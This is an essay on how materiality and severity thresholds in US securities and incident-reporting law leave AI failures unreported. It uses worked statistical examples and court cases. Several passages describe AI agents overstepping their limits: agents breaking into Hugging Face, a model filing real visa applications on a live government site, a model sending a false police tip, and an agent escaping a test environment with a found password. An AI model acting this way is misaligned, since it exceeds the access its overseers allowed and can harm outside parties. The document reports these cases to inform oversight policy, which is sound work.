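# Materiality thresholds and the AI failures that go unreported

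## What materiality means and what learning requires of a report

Most laws that make companies report their failures cover only failures that are important enough, a test lawyers often call materiality. Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella described the gap this leaves in artificial intelligence in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (16 September 2026). Under US law, a company that finds alarming behaviour in a model during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no data breach, no effect on investors, no harm to consumers and no industry-specific reporting rule.

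Most existing reporting duties depend on an incident's consequences. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that they judge material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Merken and Scarcella found no general duty to report when a developer first sees a model deceive people or evade its restrictions. Whether developers must report such behavior had become a pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that its AI agents (systems that act on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

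The federal government has acted since then, but not by passing a law. In October a White House task force on advanced AI said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. But on 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that no federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", cases in which an agent gets out of the environment meant to contain it. No breakout had clearly met the threshold in the state laws on the most capable AI models either.

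### Material to whom

Materiality is the legal test of whether a fact or event is important enough to a named audience that a company must disclose it. In *Materiality in Corporate Governance*, Eccles and Youmans (2015) describe materiality as specific to the company, dependent on the audience and the time frame, and ultimately a matter for the board's judgment. They also stress that it is binary. US courts do not speak of degrees of materiality, and a company has to report a fact only if it is material. The company makes this assessment itself, so a company that has had a failure is the first to judge whether it matters. Investors have no say unless they sue.

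What counts as material can depend on the audience. Some companies apply two tests side by side, one for how a matter affects the company's finances and one for how the company affects people and the environment. CISL's *Double materiality* gives the example of the telecoms company Telefónica, which in its 2021 assessment rated water and wastewater management as material only for the outside world, and the physical effects of climate change as material only for its own finances. For the outward-looking test, EFRAG's *ESRS Implementation Guidance IG1* (2023), which explains the European sustainability reporting standards, tells companies to weigh the severity and likelihood of potential impacts as well as actual ones. A materiality test can therefore include harm that has not yet happened, but whether it does depends on who wrote the test and for whom.

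Engineers need to know about some failures that an investor could reasonably ignore. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. According to Hoefer, the department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. The episode still matters to engineers because it shows that a test page failing to load can be enough to send the model to the real site.

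This mismatch is older than AI. Lipton pointed out in *Not Everything is About Investors* (2019) that only the federal securities laws require US companies to publish a general picture of their operations, and that regulators, competitors, employees and local communities have long relied on documents meant for investors. People who want information for other reasons must therefore argue that it is financially relevant, a problem Lipton had already described in *Mixed Company* (2018). A company that does not offer its securities to the public owes none of these disclosures, even when the information matters to others.

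### Harm and lessons

A failure report can be used to measure both how much harm the event did and how much people can learn from it, and the two are not necessarily correlated. The second quantity, called early-warning value, is how much the report improves the estimate of, or the defence against, a later and worse failure.

In the first of two invented events, someone at a retailer types a wrong figure into a price table, and the company's AI sales agent spends a weekend selling televisions at a tenth of their price. The company loses $30 million. Staff then find the error within an hour, correct it, and learn nothing new about AI. In the second event, an agent in an AI developer's sealed test environment finds a password in an old log file and uses it to reach an outside server. It finds nothing there that helps with its task and goes back to work. The developer loses no money, but it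 now knows that an agent can get out of the test environment. Any other developer that builds its test environments the same way probably has the same flaw.

Engineers can learn a lot from the harmless escape. Suppose they had been 95% sure that the environment was sound, meaning that an agent would escape in one run in a million, and had put the other 5% on a flaw that would let an agent escape in one run in a thousand. An escape is a thousand times likelier if the flaw exists, so by Bayes' rule a single escape raises the odds of a flaw from 1 to 19 to about 53 to 1, or from 5% to 98%. The expected rate of escapes rises about nineteenfold, from roughly one run in 20,000 to one in 1,000. These changes depend on how far the event departs from what people believed beforehand, not on how much damage it did. The typing error cost $30 million but doesn't change anyone's estimates, because everybody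 already knew that people mistype figures.

England's National Health Service has separated the two measures. It used to require investigations of all incidents that met the criteria for a "serious incident", and only those. The NHS's *The way we respond to patient safety incidents is changing* explains that the newer framework drops this requirement, partly so that staff can look at events below the old threshold "where important learning can still be gained".

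A report also has to contain the right information for people to learn from it. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the record of a project that compared high-hazard industries, gives three uses for reports of small failures. They can reveal a way of failing that nobody had put into the risk model, show a trend where accidents are too rare to show one, and keep an organisation from growing complacent. A date and a damage figure do little to help with any of these. To find a new way of failing, an investigator needs the chain of causes. For AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), that means logs of what the agent did and what permissions it had, along with records of who approved the design and which safeguards the developer thought were in place. To see a trend, someone has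 to count the same kind of event in the same way for years.

Small failures can be easier to investigate than serious accidents, which may destroy the system and lead witnesses to hire lawyers. The National Academy of Engineering notes that after a small failure, the system is usually intact and people are more willing to talk.

Near misses are also easier to misread than accidents, because they show both that something went wrong and that the system survived it. NASA had photographs good enough to check for falling foam on 79 space shuttle missions, and on 65 of them foam had come off the external tank and struck the orbiter. Its staff documented the strikes carefully, but because the shuttles kept coming home, they gradually and wrongly concluded that the strikes were normal. In 2003, a foam strike destroyed Columbia.

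Safety learning and accountability also conflict, because a company that expects a fine is unlikely to volunteer a candid account of its own mistake. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few try to serve both goals.

### Thresholds, triggers and near misses

A reporting threshold separates the events that a rule requires a company to report from those it does not. A failure below the threshold is a sub-threshold event. The term describes a failure's status under a particular rule, not how much the failure matters. The same event can be sub-threshold under a securities rule and reportable under an aviation rule.

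Any reporting threshold a regulator sets will produce two kinds of error. If the threshold is high or very precisely worded, events that signal real danger go unreported, especially those nobody anticipated. If it is low, false alarms can swamp the system and persuade people that it is of little use. The National Academy of Engineering cautions that in a new or immature technology, it may be impossible to define precisely which early signs companies should report. It was not writing about AI, but the caution is relevant there too.

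Rules differ in what triggers the duty to report. A harm-based trigger is met only once injury, damage or loss has occurred, while an event-type trigger is met when a listed kind of event occurs, whether or not it caused harm. If a factory must report any fire that injures a worker, the trigger is harm-based; if it must report any fire at all, the trigger is event-type. Sidhu and colleagues found that official definitions of an AI incident mostly lean towards harm that has already happened, while several public databases of AI incidents also include events that only might have caused harm.

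By contrast, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* was published in October 2026 by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA). It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts whether or not anyone outside is affected. This definition is worded as an event-type trigger, but the guidance is voluntary, so it creates no duty to report.

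A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing within metres of each other. A precursor is an event that completes part of the chain leading to a serious accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) treats a near miss as a particularly severe kind of precursor, one further event away from an accident. Many precursors are much further from disaster. One paper in the National Academies volume describes a precursor as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of something worse, so some precursors also do harm themselves. For example, a small fire that burns a worker's hand can be a precursor of an explosion.

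The federal guidance uses "near-miss" to mean an event that nearly became a control incident. An agent that escapes its test environment and damages nothing has had a near miss in the ordinary sense, because it could have done harm. NIST, NSA and CISA would count that escape as a control incident. In their sense, a near miss would be an available escape route that the agent had not yet used.

An escalating risk is one whose events become more frequent or more severe over time. A long enough record of past events is a fair guide to future ones when the risk is steady, but it gives too low an estimate when the risk is escalating, and faster escalation makes the error larger. The order and dates of the events therefore matter as well as their number.

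### Four places where a failure can be lost

A failure may go undetected. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October, so for about two months no reporting rule could have led to a report. Automated monitoring does not catch every failure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, though mature high-risk industries have such systems.

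Failures can also go unreported because the person who notices them does not write them down. According to the National Academy of Engineering, some organisations prefer to report precursors orally because a written report can become evidence against them if an accident follows. Workplace injuries give an idea of how many cases can go missing. *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* (Marcum, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that the main US survey of employers misses 20% to 70% of cases when compared with workers' compensation claims, which are themselves incomplete. Employers presumably never heard about some of those injuries, so poor record-keeping cannot explain the whole shortfall. Close calls, in which nobody is hurt, are probably recorded even less often.

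A company can also record a failure, learn from it, and tell no authority. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood their instructions in a similar way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew reported it through United's new internal programme, and United alerted all of its own pilots, but there was no established channel for alerting pilots at other airlines. Much the same thing happened before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve a year and a half earlier and documented the event, but the lesson did not reach Three Mile Island.

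Finally, a report may go no further than the authority that receives it. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that EU rules do not require developers to share the lessons of such incidents routinely across the industry. The report then informs the regulator but not other developers, whose systems may have the same weakness.

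A reporting threshold directly determines which incidents in a company's records must be reported to the authority. It affects publication only when the duty is itself a duty to publish, as with a public company's filing to investors, or when the authority publishes the reports it receives. It does not directly affect whether the company detects or records an incident. Even if the law had required a report of every unintended action by every model, the false tip in Philadelphia would still have gone unnoticed until September, unless the requirement had also given Anthropic a reason to look sooner.

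## What a severity threshold removes from the record, with numbers

A small worked example shows how much a threshold can remove. Its figures are invented round numbers and do not describe any real company or industry.

Suppose an industry has an average of 200 AI failures a year, occurring at random but at a steady average rate. Each costs at least $10,000, and the costs follow a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare but not negligible. The chance that a failure costs more than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the minimum cost and α, the tail index, determines how quickly failures become rarer as the cost rises. If α is 1, half of the failures cost less than $20,000, one in ten costs more than $100,000, and one in a hundred costs more than $1 million.

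Now suppose the law requires a report only when a failure costs more than $10 million. One failure in 1,000 (10,000/10,000,000) exceeds that threshold. At 200 failures a year, that is 0.2 reports a year, or one every five years on average. There is a 37% chance (e^−1) of no report at all in any given five years.

An index of 1 is a reasonable choice for costly accidents. Chen and Wang (2024) collected estimates in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' losses from failed processes and systems, and about 1 for some fire losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found indices below 1 for cyber losses between 2008 and 2020. A curve with an index of 1 or below has no finite average. Real losses have a ceiling, but the average of a real sample still depends heavily on its few largest entries, so analysts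 usually work with logarithms or ranks.

Statisticians call a record "truncated" when it omits everything below some level. Banks have worked with truncated records for decades, with thresholds much lower than $10 million. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (Shevchenko and Temnov, 2009) reports that a bank's internal records typically start at around €10,000, one consortium of banks pools losses above €20,000, and a commercial database of publicly reported losses starts at $1 million. A company that kept records as banks do would capture nearly every failure in the example.

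### The cost of every failure doubles each year

The example so far has assumed steady risk. Suppose instead that all costs rise smoothly, doubling every year, while the number of failures stays at 200. After one year the minimum cost is $20,000 and the median is $40,000. Something like this may be happening with AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring them, argues that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising.

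The distribution of costs among reported failures stays the same as costs rise. Among failures above the threshold L, the share that cost more than x is (m/x) divided by (m/L), which is L/x and doesn't depend on the minimum cost m. With L at $10 million, half of the reported failures cost more than $20 million and one in ten costs more than $100 million. Rising costs make the failures already above the threshold more expensive, but they also push smaller failures over it, and with a Pareto curve the two effects cancel exactly.

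The number of reports does change. The share of failures above the threshold is m/L, so it doubles whenever m doubles.

| Year | Median cost of all failures at start of year | Expected reports during the year | Median cost of reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 0.3 | $20 million |
| 2 | $40,000 | 0.6 | $20 million |
| 3 | $80,000 | 1.2 | $20 million |
| 4 | $160,000 | 2.3 | $20 million |
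| 5 | $320,000 | 4.6 | $20 million |
| 6 | $640,000 | 9.2 | $20 million |

The pattern breaks only after about ten years, when even the cheapest failure costs $10 million and companies have to report everything.

In the full record, by contrast, the count stays flat at 200 a year and only the costs show the growth, so a complete list of failures that left out their severity would miss it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a similar problem with incidents involving automated vehicles. Their frequency had stabilised, but a score weighted by severity showed a weak upward trend that chance would produce about 8% of the time. The data could hardly settle whether the trend was real, since 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor and only three were rated substantial.

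US railways must report train accidents that cause damage above a set sum. If that sum stayed fixed while repairs became more expensive, the number of reported accidents would rise even if the railways were no more dangerous. The Federal Railroad Administration (2019) therefore adjusts the threshold for wages and equipment prices, so that each year's count covers accidents above the same real level of damage. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Annual Adjustment of Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents* (1997) set the threshold at $6,600 for 1998, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Monetary Threshold Notice* sets it at $12,600 for 2026. The regulator removes the effect of rising repair costs because it treats that effect as a distortion, whereas in the AI example the rise in costs is the danger itself.

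### How long each record takes to show the growth

With the full record, an analyst can plot the natural logarithm of each failure's cost against its date and measure the slope. If costs double every year, the slope is ln 2, or 0.693 a year. With a tail index of 1, the logarithms scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1. The dates of 200 failures spread evenly over one year have a variance of 1/12, so the standard error of the slope (the typical size of its chance error) is 1/√(200/12), or 0.245. After one year, the slope is therefore 0.693/0.245 = 2.8 standard errors above zero. If costs were steady, a slope at least that steep would occur by chance about once in 400 tries.

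The threshold record contains only the dates of the reports. Reports start at a rate of 0.2 a year and double annually, so the growth rate is ln 2, or 0.693, and the expected number after T years is 0.2 × (2^T − 1)/0.693. After one year, when the full record already shows the growth, the expected number is 0.29, and there is a 75% chance that nobody has reported anything. After five and a half years it is 12.8. Those reports bunch towards the end of the period, so the variance of their dates is only about 1.38 years squared. The standard error of the growth rate is therefore 1/√(12.8 × 1.38), or 0.238, and the growth rate is 2.9 times its standard error. That ratio passes the 2.8 mark about a month earlier.

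The threshold record takes about five and a half years and some 13 reports to show what the full record shows in one year. By then, every kind of failure costs about 45 times what it did at the start.

Thirteen events are few for this kind of calculation, but simulations suggest the answer is about right. *Tests for an Increasing Trend in the Intensity of a Poisson Process* (Bain, Engelhardt and Wright, 1983) compared six ways of detecting a rising rate of random events. The Laplace test, which checks whether the events fall later on average than the midpoint of the period, was the best at detecting exponential growth. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, it detected the growth in 48% to 81% of runs when ten events were expected and in 89% to 99% when twenty were expected, depending on how steep the growth was.

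The gap depends on the assumptions. With a tail index of 0.65, in the middle of the range for cyber losses, reports are more common to begin with, and the full record takes about 1.3 years to reach 2.8 standard errors while the threshold record takes about 4.3. With an index of 1.2, the figures are 0.9 and 6.1 years. An analyst who already knew that one report every five years was normal would become suspicious after about four years, but nobody knows the normal rate for a new technology. Cost estimates for small failures may also be poor. If they were typically out by a factor of seven, the full record would take 1.7 years, still far less than the threshold record's five and a half.

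### More failures, costlier failures or a lower threshold

Even after 13 reports, the analyst can't tell what has changed. The reports would have arrived on the same schedule and in the same sizes if costs had stayed the same and the number of failures had doubled every year instead. In Shevchenko and Temnov's notation, events above a threshold L arrive at the rate λ(1 − F(L)), where λ is the rate of all events and F(L) is the share below the threshold. The analyst can estimate only this product from the dates of the reports, and in this example the sizes don't help to separate the two factors.

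A change in the threshold is a third possible explanation. Shevchenko and Temnov note that an unknown change in the threshold may be hard to distinguish from a change in the rate of events. They doubt that this matters much in practice, and for a bank with a written threshold they are probably right. It matters more for a materiality test, because each company judges for itself what is important enough to disclose. If companies disclosed more out of caution after a scandal, and their reports gave no costs, the public would see the same rise in reports as if AI had become more dangerous.

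Counting the failures below the threshold would help a good deal. In *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk*, Hadley, Joe and Nolde (2021) simulated 14 years of bank losses, hid those below a threshold, and tried to estimate the hidden share. When the true share was 20%, estimates from the truncated data averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. When the analyst also knew how many losses had fallen below the threshold, though not their sizes, the estimates averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of about one point. These figures make the truncated data look more reliable than they are, because they cover only the 860 of the 2,000 simulations in which both methods gave an answer. In the AI example, an annual count would show that the number of failures was steady, so the growth must lie in their cost. It would not show this any sooner,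 because the growth would still be visible only in the reports.

### What large events can show on their own

There is a reasonable case for looking only at large events. Suppose that the index is 1 and no failure in the example could cost more than $10 billion. Each tenfold range of costs then contributes the same amount to the expected cost, and there are three such ranges below the threshold and three above it. The one failure in 1,000 that companies must report therefore accounts for about half of the expected cost. Banks have used a similar argument to justify ignoring their small losses. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) adds that a threshold spares them from having to collect too many small losses.

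Extreme value statistics, the study of rare and large events, has a standard method called peaks over threshold that discards the small ones. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods worse than any on record. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which an event exceeds a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that the excess is greater than x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ), where ξ describes how heavy the tail is and σ sets the scale. In the AI example, ξ is 1 and σ equals the $10 million threshold, and neither changes when the cost scale doubles. Reports alone can therefore give a sound estimate of how severe the worst failures are relative to other reported ones. Thirteen reports would be enough to estimate the tail index to within about 28%.

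Including small events can make such an estimate worse. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) explains that a threshold that is too high leaves too few events, while one that is too low lets in ordinary events that may follow a different pattern and distort the extrapolation. The paper reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and suggests that an analyst needs at least 20 or so events above it. At the example's original rate of 0.2 reports a year, collecting 20 reports would take a century.

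A statistician's threshold also differs from a legal one because the statistician still has the data below it. Belzile and Davison tested their procedures on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, collected between 1878 and 2016, and could try different thresholds. When a law sets the threshold in advance and no company publishes what falls below it, outsiders can't try a lower one.

How much a threshold hides also depends on the tail of the cost distribution. The exact cancellation in the example happens only with a pure Pareto curve. Suppose costs instead followed an exponential curve, on which very large values become rare much faster, again with one failure in 1,000 above $10 million. Doubling the cost scale would raise that share to one in 32 and the expected number of reports from 0.2 to 6.3 a year, which a regulator would notice within months. The average amount by which a reported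 failure exceeded the threshold would also double, from about $1.4 million to $2.9 million. Thresholds conceal growth best when the tail is heavy, as it seems to be for cyber losses. Whether the tail is heavy for AI failures is less clear. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the severity of errors by 21 language models on a scale from 0 to 4 and found that a pure power law, the family to which the Pareto curve belongs, was not the best fit for any of them. But those scores are for wrong answers, and the costs of agents' failures may follow a different distribution.

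Heavy tails also make a quiet period hard to interpret. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) recommends waiting three times the average interval between large events before claiming that they have become rarer, because a gap that long has only about a 5% chance of arising by luck. In the example, this means 15 years without a report. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) applied similar reasoning to the relative peace since the Second World War. In simulations where the risk of war never changed, 62% of the histories contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the postwar period.

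### If small and large failures have different causes

The full record's advantage depends on the assumption that small and large failures share causes, so that whatever makes one kind costlier does the same to the other. This is why, in the example, 200 mostly cheap failures can give warning of a $10 million one. The assumption may not hold for AI. Wang found that models' errors on easy questions poorly predicted how many severe errors they made on hard ones. Seismologists have a similar dispute. *Microearthquakes preceding a M4.2 Earthquake Offshore Istanbul* says that seismologists had rarely seen small tremors before moderate earthquakes partly because detection thresholds were too high. But according to *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026), the value of such tremors for prediction remains highly controversial.

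Suppose that the 200 ordinary failures come from typing errors and broken links, that their costs are steady, and that none ever reaches $10 million. A separate flaw causes all the failures above the threshold, at a rate that starts at 0.2 a year and doubles annually. The threshold record still takes five and a half years to show the growth, and adding the ordinary failures to the record doesn't shorten that time. After a year of flat costs, an analyst who assumed that all the failures shared a cause would wrongly conclude, with an apparent confidence of 2.8 standard errors, that costs were not doubling. If instead only the ordinary failures were getting costlier, the same analyst would wrongly infer from the full record that the failures above the threshold were getting worse too.

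Real failures probably come from a mixture of worsening and stable causes. Suppose 20 of the 200 failures each year come from a flaw whose costs are doubling, and the other 180 come from stable causes. An analyst who can identify the 20 will see the growth in about two years. An analyst who knows the cost of every failure but not the cause will need about five, because the stable failures dilute the trend. An analyst who has only the reports above $10 million will need about eight.

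## Securities law and the reasonable investor

US courts decide whether a failure is material by asking whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. No US law sets a fixed sum, like the $10 million in the worked example, above which a public company must tell investors about a failure. The courts' test is more flexible than a fixed sum, because a failure that costs little can be material if it changes the company's prospects. But the test is still based on what matters to people deciding whether to buy, sell or vote shares.

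### How the courts built the test

The Supreme Court set out the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries had bought about a third of the voting shares in TSC Industries and proposed to take over its assets. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the deal left out facts about how far National already controlled the company. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court feared that such a low bar would lead nervous managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. The Court also described a material fact as one that would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

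The "total mix" wording matters when failures repeat. The first news that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment may alter the total mix of information a good deal. News of the tenth escape alters it less, because investors already know that agents escape, even if escapes are becoming more frequent.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that might never happen. Basic, a small industrial company, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger while it was talking to Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. The Court rejected the argument that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed on a price and structure. It adopted a test from a 1968 appeals court ruling, under which courts weigh the probability that the event will occur against its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". A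 merger is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so even an uncertain one may be material.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), notes that people who work on AI risk also weigh probability against magnitude. But they usually count harm to everyone, while the Court considered what the event would mean for the company.

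In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, warned against judging materiality by numbers alone. Many companies and auditors had assumed that an error of less than 5% in the accounts did not matter. The staff accepted 5% as a starting point, but said that a much smaller error could be material if it turned a loss into a profit, for example. A small illegal payment could also be material if it might reasonably lead to a large liability or loss of revenue. Such a payment resembles a near miss because the main concern is what could follow, but the potential loss must still be the company's own.

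*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is the most encouraging of these rulings for anyone who wants early warnings. Matrixx made Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of its sales. Doctors and researchers had told the company about more than ten patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. Matrixx told investors that revenue would rise by 50%, and later raised that forecast to 80%. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that so few reports could not be material because they did not show a statistically significant link. The Court unanimously rejected this argument, noting that doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence. It also said that the mere existence of such reports did not make them material, and that courts had to look at their source, content and context.

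A handful of early reports can be material long before there are enough to prove a trend, which took 13 reports in the worked example. But the ruling concerned a product that brought in most of the company's revenue. Ten worrying reports about a minor product, or about an internal test of an unreleased AI model, would make a weaker case for materiality.

### Why silence is often lawful

A company does not have to disclose a fact just because it is material. It has to disclose the fact only if it also has a duty to speak, and *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) shows how much a company can omit when it has no such duty.

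A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids in large tanks, including a heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to describe known trends of this kind, and that its silence was therefore fraud.

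The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main antifraud rule, investors can sue over a false statement or a half-truth, but not over a pure omission. The Court illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake: saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

The SEC can still act, despite the ruling, against a company that leaves out something its rules require. Investors who buy in a public offering also have a stronger claim, because the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for omitting a required material fact from its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares. Outside those cases, a company that describes part of a failure may take on more legal risk than one that never mentions it.

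A federal appeals court reasoned in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that a warning about what could happen may mislead investors if the company knows that it has already happened. In March 2018 Google found that a software bug had exposed private profile data from its social network Google+ to outside developers. The bug might have affected up to 500,000 accounts, though Google found no evidence that any developer had misused the data. Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court let the investors' claim go ahead, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

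As far as Google could tell, the bug had harmed nobody, so in this case securities law covered something very like a near miss. But it did so years later, through a lawsuit, after *The Wall Street Journal* had uncovered the bug. The court also had a misleading statement to consider. If Alphabet had not had to file a quarterly report and had said nothing about its risks, the investors would have had much less to sue over.

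### A rare catastrophe and the value of a company

It might seem that a large enough AI catastrophe would always be material under *Basic*, however unlikely it was. The arithmetic shows otherwise.

A hypothetical AI developer is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was seeking in November according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). The other figures in this example are invented. The developer's engineers estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance that its models will cause a catastrophe in the coming year. A test then reveals a flaw. Nobody is hurt, but the engineers raise their estimate to 1 in 10,000. The catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage to other people and make the developer's shares worthless.

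| | Before the test | After the test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe in the year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | tenfold |
| Expected loss to outsiders | $200 million | $2 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Expected loss to shareholders | $14 million | $140 million | $126 million |
| Shareholders' expected loss as a share of the company's value | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.009 percentage points |

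The test revealed a tenfold increase in the danger, yet the shares should be worth only 0.009% less. Share prices often move a hundred times that much in a day. If the flaw remained for ten years, the effect would be about ten times as large, still under 0.1%.

A worse catastrophe would not change this result, because shareholders have limited liability and cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Their expected loss, as a fraction of the company's value, therefore cannot exceed the probability of the catastrophe, whether the damage to everyone else is $20 trillion or $200 trillion. Once the shares are worthless, all further harm falls on outsiders, and insurance might not cover it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

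Materiality also depends on the size of the company. The $30 million pricing error described earlier would cost a retailer worth $300 million a tenth of its value, and a court would very probably call it material. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, the same loss is about 0.002% of its value. The developers with the most capable models are likely to be among the largest companies, so they can have the most expensive failures without reaching the threshold.

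One of two good replies to this calculation is that many investors own shares in thousands of companies through index funds. A $20 trillion catastrophe would damage the rest of their portfolio too, so they have reason to care about more than the developer's shares. The economics is sound, but the argument doesn't fit easily with *Basic*, under which courts consider the event's magnitude in light of *the company's* activity.

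The other, stronger reply is that a failure can cost a company money through lawsuits, regulators and lost customers long before any catastrophe. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, estimated that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered a cyberattack that a company had withheld, compared with about 0.7% when the company disclosed the attack itself. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, a 3.6% fall is about $50 billion, or 400 times the $126 million in the table, and even a 0.7% fall is almost $10 billion. If investors would react to news of the flaw on anything like this scale, the flaw is probably material, even though the catastrophe hardly affects the calculation.

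However, those estimates come from attacks on companies, and nobody knows whether a harmless failure in a test would move prices as much. Reputational costs also depend on how alarmed people are, which can change independently of the danger. Investors may get used to harmless escapes, as NASA's staff got used to foam strikes. Each failure would then do less reputational damage as failures became more common, and the case for calling the next one material would weaken while the risk was growing.

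### Item 1.05 and the four business days

Public companies announce important events between their regular reports on Form 8-K. In 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, which requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident, and its material or reasonably likely material impact on the company.

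The four business days start only when the company concludes that the incident is material. Suppose it discovers an intrusion on Monday 1 June 2026 and concludes on Friday 26 June that the intrusion is material. The filing is due on Thursday 2 July, a month after the discovery. The SEC's instructions require the company to decide "without unreasonable delay", but set no fixed deadline for the decision. If the company reasonably concludes that the incident is immaterial, the four days never start. The US Attorney General can also postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

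The SEC defines an incident broadly, as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The occurrence may be accidental and need not have done any damage. Several small related attacks can count as one incident, so a company can't avoid the rule by judging each separately. Many near misses would fit this definition, but the materiality test excludes most of them, because an intrusion that did no damage will rarely matter enough to investors to require disclosure.

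The definition also concerns the reporting company's own systems. If an AI developer's agent breaks into another organisation, the systems in jeopardy are mainly the victim's, so the victim would be the more obvious company to file. It would have to do so only if it is publicly traded and considers the break-in material.

In the first months of Item 1.05, some companies used it for incidents they did not consider material. In January 2024, Microsoft reported that hackers linked to the Russian state had got into the email accounts of some of its senior leaders. It said the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. The report was valuable to anyone defending other companies against the same group, regardless of what the attack cost Microsoft.

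On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's division of corporation finance, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. He was concerned that investors would otherwise confuse serious incidents with minor ones. Companies could report immaterial incidents, and those they had not yet assessed, under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for other events. If a company later decided that such an incident was material, it would have four business days to file under Item 1.05. Gerding also reminded companies to consider damage to their reputation and customer relationships, as well as their finances, when judging materiality.

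The statement probably made the Item 1.05 filings easier for investors to interpret, but it also made clear that reporting an incident below the threshold is voluntary. A company that reports one attracts attention and perhaps lawsuits that a competitor can avoid by keeping quiet about a similar incident.

Companies filed only a few dozen reports under Item 1.05 in its first year, according to law firms that track them. In 2024 the FBI received more than 3,000 complaints about ransomware alone. Many of those victims were private companies, schools or local governments that don't have to report to the SEC, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many material incidents companies failed to disclose.

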